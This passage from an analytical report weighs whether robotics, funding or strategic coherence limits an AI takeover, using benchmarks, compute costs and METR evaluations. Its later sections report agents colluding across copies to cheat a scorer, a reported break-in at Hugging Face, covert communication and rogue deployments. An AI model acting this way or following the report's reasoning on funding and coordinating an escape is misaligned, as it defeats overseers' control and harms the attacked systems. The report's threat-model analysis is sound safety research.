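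Hiring fewer people also costs less. At Forethought's figure of $40,000 a year for a US manual worker, ten million people would cost $400 billion a year and a thousand would cost $40 million. Whether AI systems could pay these amounts depends on their funding rather than on robotics.

### Simpler machines and stranger ones

Lee thinks specialised robots will usually beat humanoid ones. A robot bolted to the factory floor is cheaper, lasts longer and can do 90 percent of a task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest. Cotra agrees that specialised machines could greatly reduce the share of work left to people, but she thinks automating the remaining tasks might need humanoids or something more exotic.

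Specialised machines would therefore help AI systems gain lasting control by reducing the number of people whose obedience they need. The AI systems still couldn't survive human extinction unless somebody also automated the last few percent of the work.

People are also buying robots that an AI system might take over. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that if advanced AI arrives after robots have spread widely, a software update might be enough to make millions of them act for an adversary. The limit would then be access to existing robots, not the ability to build new ones. But the paper is mostly about damage and disruption, which are easier to achieve than keeping a power grid running for years. A household robot or delivery drone could do harm without being able to replace a transformer.

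Cotra's other alternative is biology-like technology. Very capable AI systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny machines that copy themselves, without the long process of scaling up robots. Forethought places this technology in its final stage and estimates how fast the technology could multiply by looking at living things, since bacteria can double in hours and fruit fly populations in days.

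This is the only substitute on the list that could work in a scenario where humans go extinct and AI systems survive, and it is also the most speculative. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find something, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that aircraft outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The research would also involve a lot of laboratory work, so this route would still need physical action, though not a billion robots.

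### How fast could robots multiply?

Forethought's second stage would begin once robots and other machines could do all physical work, including making more of themselves. Forethought calls this feedback loop an industrial explosion. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought expects the first doubling under full automation to take about a year, although an appendix to the same note ends with an estimate of "a few years".

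It reaches this estimate in two ways. First, each year US manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its machines and buildings, so it could in principle reproduce them in about two years, and AI management might cut this to one. Second, a $100,000 robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories raises this to a year or two, and savings on human planning and management bring it back to about a year.

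Suppose there are 50,000 capable robots at the start. Reaching 100 million, the lower of Lee's two figures, takes about 11 doublings, or 11 years at a constant one year each. Forethought thinks the growth rate itself would double after every one to five doublings, because production gets cheaper with experience. With the rate doubling after every three doublings, the total is about five and a half years if the first doubling takes one year, and 16 if it takes three. These totals are not far from Lee's 10 to 20 years, so the two sides differ less about scaling than their headline forecasts suggest.

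Forethought's estimates don't account for robots wearing out, which is where Lee's worry about repairs applies. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models humanoid robots as a population. Its main condition is that robots can multiply by their own work only if they make new ones faster than old ones go out of service. A fleet that doubles every year needs net growth of about 0.69 robots per robot per year. To sustain that, each robot must build about 0.8 a year if robots last ten years, 1.7 if they last one year, and 53 if they last a week. Robots that break down weekly but are easy to repair would do better, but they would need a lot of repair work.

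#### What today's robots do

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a claim of more than 40,000 by the head of another Chinese industry body. Part of the spread may arise because makers disagree about whether a robot on wheels counts as humanoid.

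All the counts show humanoid robot shipments growing rapidly. Smart Analytics Global, which gives the lowest count, reports nearly four times as many shipments as a year earlier and forecasts 500,000 in 2030, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The article adds that few of the robots yet do economically useful work. Of the robots in the 22,000 count, 34 percent went to entertainment, 27 percent to data collection and research, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

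Reliability figures are much scarcer. In a pilot at a BMW factory, robots made by Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to IBTimes Australia's *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026). That is about 26 hours a week, less than one full-time worker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that a robot can work about five times as many hours as an employee on a 40-hour week. The pilot's schedule may explain the low total. The IBTimes article is a ranking, which makes it a weak source, and it gives no breakdown rate or repair cost, which Lee's argument depends on.

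Price is not the main obstacle. IBTimes Australia lists a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at $13,500. Forethought calculates that a robot at this price would pay for itself in about three weeks if it could do the work of a productive person around the clock. If robots could do that, buyers would be ordering millions of them.

### Where physical action binds

Physical action is very probably what limits AI systems today from causing human extinction and surviving it. Once people are dead they can't do the work in place of robots, specialised machines can't do all of it, and self-copying technology doesn't exist. RAND's condition that AI systems must be able to operate without human maintainers applies to this outcome. How long the limit will last is much less certain, and Cotra's and Lee's median estimates are four decades apart. If Cotra is right that cognition holds robots back,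 progress in AI research would be the better measure of how close this outcome is.

Robotics alone does not limit lasting AI control over a society where people still do essential physical work. Millions of people already do that work, but AI systems lack a reliable way to control them. Automation would still help, because a hundred thousand workers are easier to keep under control than ten million. Better machines and greater influence over people can partly substitute for each other, so this outcome could become easier to achieve even without robots that work unaided.

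Neither agents that persist on other people's computers nor an unauthorised deployment inside one company has to wait for robots at all.

One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots with human dexterity so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Such a ban would be costly, and every country would have to enforce it. If it worked, it would block the robot route to extinction and preserve people's power to stop work, but AI systems could still gain control through people who had reasons to keep working.

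## Test the claim that sustained funding is the limit

AI systems that run outside their developer's control need computers, and somebody has to keep paying for them. If the systems rent the computers themselves, they have to earn at least as much as they spend, or the provider will eventually close the account. Funding could therefore limit any scenario that lasts for months or years. The claim that it is the limit holds only if the systems can't earn enough, can't find anyone else to pay, and can't reach their goal before the money runs out.

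### The break-even condition

An AI population pays its own way when

$$y > c, \qquad c = \frac{g\,p}{n}$$

Here $y$ is the average income per agent-hour, counting idle hours, and $c$ is the running cost per agent-hour. The server has $g$ chips that rent for $p$ dollars an hour each, and it runs $n$ agents at once.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour for renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A server with eight H100s therefore costs $21.92 an hour, or about $192,000 a year. If it runs, for illustration, 20 agents at once, each agent costs $1.10 an hour. That is far below a human wage, but an agent that finds paid work for only one hour in ten has to earn about $11 in that hour to cover its cost. The server costs the same when it runs only one agent, so the cost per agent is much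 higher for a very small population.

The result is sensitive to the rental price. The median advertised rate in the same week was $3.53, which raises the cost of an agent-hour to $1.41. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that H100 rents rose 35 percent from January 2026. A population that earned 20 percent more than its costs in January would have ended up about 11 percent short of covering them if its income stayed the same. Analysts can now update the calculation daily because S&P Global Energy publishes US rental prices for four Nvidia chips.

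### One-time sums and steady income

A reserve of money can cover a shortfall for a while. If the population's total cost per hour is $C$ and its total income is $Y$, a reserve $R$ lasts

$$t = \frac{R}{C - Y}$$

With no income, $1 million would keep one of these servers running for about five years, but a hundred of them for only 19 days. If income covered 80 percent of the cost, the same $1 million would keep the hundred running for 95 days.

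A single large gift, sale or theft is not evidence of sustained funding, though it may be all that a short route needs. The analyst has to compare the reserve with the cost of operating for the length of the critical path. Running a hundred servers for two years would cost about $38 million at the October price, and a population that started with this sum would need no income to pay for them.

### Running a shop

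Shopkeeping experiments test whether a model can turn a starting sum into a steady income. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. They built it mainly to test consistency over long periods, but they also point out that running the machine involves acquiring capital, an ability that could be used for harm.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the task to 20 simulated machines that share a warehouse. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and spent 180 simulated days choosing products, setting prices, ordering stock and paying for refill visits. Real sales records determined simulated customer demand. The study ran five models three times each and compared them with a program that follows simple stock-control rules.

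| Operator | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Asset growth per dollar of model cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 1,117 |
| Simple rules | 211 | no model cost |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 1,920 |

All 15 attempts made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple rules. Most of the growth came from owning a working business, which an AI population would first have to acquire.

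The models cost very little to run. GPT-6.1 Sol used an estimated $240 of computing in 180 days, at the price its developer charges outside customers. But the business's assets grew by only about $210 a day, at roughly seven yuan to the dollar, while an eight-chip server costs $526 a day. An agent that could buy computing in small amounts could pay for it from the shop's earnings. A population of agents that had to rent whole servers would need two or three such businesses for each server.

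Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They instructed the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to make a profit and told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*). The shop lost money over time. In the second phase, newer models with better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). One of the most effective changes was making the model check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

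The later shop had outlets in three cities, but its customers were mostly Anthropic's own staff. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved purchases and had to get the models out of awkward deals. A profitable week would meet the break-even condition only if the margin also covered the cost of this help and of running the models.

### Selling freelance work

A population with no business to run could sell its labour. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them for clients on freelance platforms. The projects include design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's.

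The best agent in 2025, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, enough to rent one server for about three days. They averaged $287 each, less than half the $633 average for all the projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8 percent, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Part of the rise may come from more generous test conditions. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives an earlier limit of $30 of computing per project. The newer tests allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

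A rough break-even check multiplies the success rate by the average value of a project:

| Model | Accepted | Expected income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

The models usually spent less than the limit, so they may have made a profit. But if the projects Fable 5 completed paid as little as those Manus completed, its expected income would be only about $45. The models probably came close to breaking even on computing costs alone. However, no client would keep hiring a freelancer who fails more than five times in six.

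An agent could do better by taking only the jobs it is good at, such as simple web graphics or report writing, but it would have to know when its work was good enough. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent.

The index also excludes work that requires talking to a client or joining a team, and every project in it comes with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such tests would not imply full automation of digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. To earn a living, an AI population would also have to find clients and get them to pay.

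### Customers, competitors and chips

Even skilled agents need enough customers. Earning $100 per attempt, the agents on one server would have to attempt about 1,900 projects a year to cover its rent. A hundred servers, running 2,000 agents, would need 190,000 projects. The data firm Vollna analysed more than 2.2 million projects posted on the freelance platform Upwork in 2025, and clients would have to give these agents almost one in eleven of them. Holden Karnofsky's scenario involves several hundred million copies. At $1.10 an hour each, even a hundred million would cost about $960 billion a year. They would also need 40 million chips, and renting that many would push the price up.

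The small jobs that an AI could most easily do are disappearing, because clients can give them to an AI themselves. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that Upwork's managers see AI cutting into contracts of $500 or less. The median project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $200. Contracts for generative AI work on Upwork grew 90 percent in a year, but the average income from each fell 13 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. These findings are compatible, because such projects may pay more than others but less than they did a year ago.

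Competition could be a harder limit than the number of customers. An unauthorised copy of a model sells the same work as an authorised one, but customers of the authorised copy also get an invoice, support and a company they can sue. If prices settle near the costs of suppliers who pay $2.74 per chip-hour, a seller who pays $3.53 loses money on every chip-hour, however skilled it is. The seller's model also falls behind as competitors move to newer ones, unless it can improve itself.

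Siddiq and Zhang analyzed about 2.3 million Upwork contracts in a working paper described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Their results suggest that after ChatGPT's release, in the categories most exposed to AI, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings became worse predictors of who was hired, and the hourly rate became a better one. That would make it easier for a newcomer to get work, but harder to profit from it.

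Chips may also be hard to get at any reasonable price. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* reports that customers in China took 384 H200 servers within about a week in October 2026. Some suppliers offer only five-year contracts, which an AI system with no legal identity can't sign for itself.

Companies wouldn't pay $2.74 an hour to rent chips unless they expected to earn at least that much from them, although some may be spending investors' money in the hope of later profits. An AI population that used chips about as well as the least profitable of these customers would roughly break even, so to grow it would have to use chips more profitably than they do.

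### Accounts and legal standing

An AI also needs somewhere to receive the money it earns. In the RepliBench tests, models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but they failed the identity checks. AISI therefore concluded that they would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system without human help.

Project Vend shows the difference between commercial skill and legal standing. The AI shopkeeper and the agent acting as its chief executive were ready to fix a price in advance for a large purchase of onions, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A better model might know the law, but it still couldn't employ anyone in its own name.

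An evaluator can give the model a working account and an authorised person to sign for it. If the model then makes money, the limit was access rather than the ability to earn. That limit may be weak in practice, because one willing person or company could provide accounts for thousands of agents. But the account holder can also empty or close those accounts, so the agents would need lasting influence over that person or company.

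Crime is another source of money, and it may not require an account in the agent's own name. But it attracts investigators, so it could easily bring in one-time sums rather than a steady income.

### When somebody else pays

Several routes to takeover don't require AI systems to earn their own income. The developer pays for an unauthorised deployment, and institutions pay when the takeover is gradual. A state might run AI systems for its own purposes and then lose control of them. People may also pay for AI systems that they profit from or sympathise with.

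*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario published on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, contains both kinds of system. In it, 70 percent of uncontrolled AIs pursue income, while both superpowers deploy autonomous systems for cyberwarfare. The scenario is speculation, so the 70 percent figure is little evidence of what would happen. But by including both kinds of system, it shows why evidence about earning skill can't settle whether the whole scenario is possible.

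On these routes the AI systems depend on the payer's consent or ignorance instead of on customers, so concealment or influence over people is more likely to be the limiting component than funding.

### Limit or delay

Limited funding stops a population whose income is below its costs, but only slows one whose income is above them. If a population spends all its income on computing each month, and prices and demand don't change, its size is multiplied by $y/c$ every month. With income 10 percent above cost, it would grow from one server to a hundred in about four years. With income 50 percent above cost, that would take about a year. With income 10 percent below cost, the population would halve in about seven months.

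A lack of funding would probably only delay agents that just need to persist. Five servers, enough for a hundred agents in the example, cost less than $1 million a year, which one supporter or a modest business could cover. Agents' success rate on freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year, so their limited ability to earn money is unlikely to protect anyone for long.

Funding is much more likely to be the limit when AI systems have to pay for a very large population, or for people to do physical work, before they gain control. At Forethought's wage figure, a thousand workers cost about as much as 200 servers. Better models alone may not remove this limit, since the same progress also improves the authorised systems that compete with them for work. The limit would disappear if a government or a large company paid the bills, or once the AI systems controlled the power stations and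 chip factories and no longer had to buy what they needed.

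## Test the claim that strategic coherence is the limit

To take over, AI systems that could pay for their computers and get physical work done would still have to keep thousands of actions directed at one goal for months while people tried to stop them. Several writers expect this ability, strategic coherence, to arrive last. If they are right, we can learn little about how close a takeover is from better robots or from AI systems earning more as freelancers. The claim is hard to test because strategic coherence covers several abilities, which may improve at different speeds.

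### Four abilities under one name

A long takeover attempt would need AI systems that can:

- hold one aim over weeks or longer, through interruptions and changed circumstances
- choose good plans against opponents who notice what is happening and respond
- recover from errors before the errors ruin the plan
- coordinate many copies, so that they share what they learn and don't work against each other

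An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. One that rereads the same written goal every morning could hold its aim for years and still make bad plans. Thousands of copies of an agent could share information perfectly and all follow the same mistaken idea. Experiments such as Vending-Bench test whether a model can manage a shop consistently over months, but the customers aren't trying to defeat it.

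Suppose a takeover route requires four abilities, and that copies of the AI can already coordinate but only gain the ability to hold an aim for long enough in year 1, to recover from enough errors in year 2 and to outplan their opponents in year 6. The route then opens in year 6. An observer who tracked "coherence" as a single score would see rapid progress for two years and expect the route to open much earlier than it does.

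### Why good strategy might arrive last

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer benwr proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. They would have to predict people's behavior, persuade them, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years. Benwr thinks AI agents won't pose an existential risk before they match humans at strategic action, but probably will soon after. Other weaknesses matter less because an agent could pay people to do what it can't, such as solving a Rubik's cube.

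One commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with hardly any money is no threat. The reply was that strategic action depends on circumstances, so an agent without the resources to rival the strongest human groups doesn't count as strategically superhuman. This answers the objection, but if the definition includes money and access, the claim comes close to the truism that AI systems can't win before they are able to win, and it no longer implies that planning skill arrives after funding or robotics.

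Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, gives two reasons why AI might become good at engineering before strategy. Engineers can test a design soon after they finish it, but the only way to judge a long-term strategy is to let the agent decide, wait years and see whether it got closer to its goals. This makes strategy hard to train. Evolution also had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement but put little pressure on engineering ability, so people may be about as inefficient at engineering as at mental arithmetic.

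In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that extra computation helps less with longer-term decisions. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks with time until they do no better than a rule of thumb. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, because many people in them react to one another. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to far outperform a human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

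Barak and Edelman support this with scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, while doctors averaged 1.2 and earned a third as much. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent. But executives' scores also rose with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in firms with 10 to 24 employees, so the skill seems to matter somewhat. Differences among people are also weak evidence about AI systems whose abilities may lie far outside the human range.

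Barak and Edelman argue more convincingly that an AI system with long-term goals would compete against people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would dominate. If they are right, a takeover would require better planning as the defenders' tools improve.

### Numbers, speed and practice

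Seth Herd, replying to Knight Lee, argued that a mediocre strategist can make up for a lack of talent by thinking longer, and that people learn wisdom mostly from other people's successes and failures, which an AI system can also read about. Knight Lee accepted part of this but suspected that the benefit levels off, because the stories people pass on are a biased sample. Knight Lee also conceded that a poor strategist could build a better one, or could win with very little strategy if it could engineer self-replicating machines.

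AI systems might also make up for weak strategic coherence with numbers, since the several hundred million copies in Karnofsky's scenario could examine far more plans than any general staff. A commenter under Barak and Edelman's essay noted that AI systems need to find only one strategy that gives them a large advantage, so showing that most elaborate strategies fail is not enough. But searching helps only if the systems can recognise a good plan, and Knight Lee doubts they can.

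Working faster doesn't shorten the time an agent has to wait for the world to respond. An agent can draft a hundred negotiating positions in a minute and still need a month to learn how a government reacts.

The other reply is that practice on long tasks will teach planning. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reports that METR's time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year. It links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing budgets.

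In 2022, Barak and Edelman saw little success for reinforcement learning outside games, a premise that now looks outdated. Their mathematical concern is still relevant. If an agent receives a reward only at the end, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 36 percent of attempts survive 20 steps, but only 0.6 percent survive 100. Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding partial progress, such as code that passes some of its tests. It is much less clear what they would reward halfway through a campaign to outmanoeuvre a government.

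### How errors add up

The same multiplication that applies to AISI's 32-step hacking range applies to any plan whose steps must all succeed. Repairing errors changes the result a great deal. Suppose a plan has $n$ steps, each goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors. If any unrepaired error ends the plan, the chance of success is

$$P = \big(1 - e(1 - r)\big)^n$$

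An agent that makes an error on 5 percent of steps and never repairs its errors completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. If it repairs half its errors, it succeeds 60 percent of the time.

| Share of errors repaired | 20 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Half | 60% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 61% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

Repairing half the errors has the same effect as making half as many, so an agent that makes mistakes constantly can still finish a long plan if it is good at noticing and repairing them. An evaluator who measures only the error rate per step will underestimate such an agent. To have the same chance of success on a plan five times as long, an agent needs to leave about a fifth as many errors unrepaired per step.

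The assumption that one unrepaired error is fatal is too harsh for most projects. It is more reasonable for a takeover attempt that relies on concealment, because a single mistake can alert people who then change the conditions for every later step. An attempt that people have already noticed would still face errors, but opponents would be trying to cause them.

### Inconsistent failures and wrong aims

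The arithmetic doesn't distinguish an agent that slips at random from one that steadily pursues the wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting the error:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from its average answer being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from its answers differing between attempts. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance's share of the total error. At 0 the model always fails in the same way, and at 1 all its errors are inconsistent.

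The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. This pattern also held across attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by harder questions taking longer. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but clearly less consistent.

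Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Larger versions learned the right target faster than they learned to keep moving towards it. They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

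This is some evidence that holding an aim lags behind other skills, but the measure is the share of failures that are inconsistent, which can rise while the number of inconsistent failures falls. For example, a model that fails 40 times in 100, with half of those failures inconsistent, has 20 inconsistent failures. If its successor fails 10 times in 100, with 80 percent of those failures inconsistent, it has only 8, yet it scores higher on incoherence. The successor is the more dangerous of the two, because a takeover scenario depends on how often the agents stray from the plan.

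The tasks also had clear right answers, and the models date from 2025. None of the tests required a model to pursue a goal of its own over weeks.

Running many copies of a model may not make up for poor strategic judgement. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Copies that vote on a plan can therefore correct one another's random errors but not a misjudgement they all share. If training never taught a model how a rival government reacts, a million copies will probably all get it wrong. The copies also have to vote before they take an irreversible action, because they can't try it several times and average the results.

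### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on long tasks. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, runs an AI agent on it six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. It reports a 50 percent horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and an 80 percent horizon, the shorter length at which it predicts an 80 percent chance.

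In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50 percent time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks, so the true value could be much higher. METR finds very similar trends for the 50 and 80 percent horizons, and AISI estimates that the 80 percent horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

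If every hour of task length carried the same risk of failure, a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 percent horizon of 14 minutes. In practice, success varies more than that between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This variation flattens the success curve, so the real 80 percent horizon could easily be shorter than 5 hours.

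Extending the trend from 16 hours gives a rough idea of what the growth rate implies:

| Task length at 50% success | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | 3.3 | 13 | 23 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 28 | 49 |

METR earlier estimated the doubling time at seven months. At the faster pace, models would have passed 40 hours, the level that TakeOverBench counts as 100 percent, by about autumn 2026.

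Two statistical checks support the growth rate of AI time horizons more than their levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was so much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, that growth over the first range is weak evidence of how fast horizons will pass a month.

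A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can work unattended or hold an aim. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Success on them is good evidence that an agent can recover from errors within one well-defined job, but it is no evidence about how the agent handles opponents and little evidence about coordination.

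#### What happens on real work

Agents do worse on the untidy tasks of an actual research team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for research tasks inside the company:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These agents completed slightly less than half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50 percent time horizon on this work was probably no more than about three hours. METR's figure for a model from the spring is at least five times as long.

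The success rates also fall more slowly with task length than a constant risk per hour implies. Doubling the length should have squared the success rate, reducing it from 46 to 21 percent, but the agents succeeded 35 percent of the time. They may be repairing errors along the way. Some kinds of work may also suit them at any length, since they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for serving models.

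Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data refute the forecasts. Naam reports that the horizon at 80 percent success on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's chart predicted. The criticism is fair when aimed at anyone who treats METR's hours as hours of ordinary work, which METR advises against. But it doesn't show that progress has stalled, because success on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the gain.

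### Judgement lags behind engineering

Knight Lee's prediction has held up fairly well. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) covers work from March to June, including eight open-ended challenges. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves an opponent,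 so the results show only that judgement in general is lagging. It is reasonable to expect the same of strategy, where feedback is even slower.

People also still direct research at a leading developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on inside access to the company. Its main estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that AI advanced research mainly by helping people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company may also keep people in charge for reasons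 other than the models' limits.

The gap between engineering and judgement may not protect anyone for long, because if faster engineering produces better models, it could also produce the training methods that close the gap. benwr considered whether AI systems that improved themselves very quickly would instead learn too little about people without dealing with them directly, but found this implausible.

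### What agents inside AI companies have done

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. In its later progress report, METR explained that agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

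Starting a small deployment may take little more than an hour's opportunity. Keeping it running requires good choices against opponents, which METR also found to be agents' weakest area in its tests. METR acknowledges that its assessment is limited because companies could withdraw silently before publication and redact information, and because it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

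METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a repeat by early December. Its Anthropic study, published in November, was about the speed of research.

The strongest evidence on coordination comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately helped each other cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

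The agents cooperated without being told to, so coordinating many copies, at least for a week, seems to be the first part of strategic coherence to develop. Conditions were favourable, though, because all the agents were taking the same test and working towards the same kind of result, so they had little to disagree about.

Their purpose was narrow. In their reasoning, agents most often said they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many also wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. Hundreds of agents worked for days, with skill and coordination, to trick a scorer they had misunderstood. METR's tests had shown the same uneven pattern.

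The investigation covered little beyond that one week, and its agreed scope excluded the safeguards and the full extent of the break-in. OpenAI has said that agents in training had been communicating without authorisation since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The agents may therefore have been more persistent than the investigators could establish.

### Which outcomes wait for strategy

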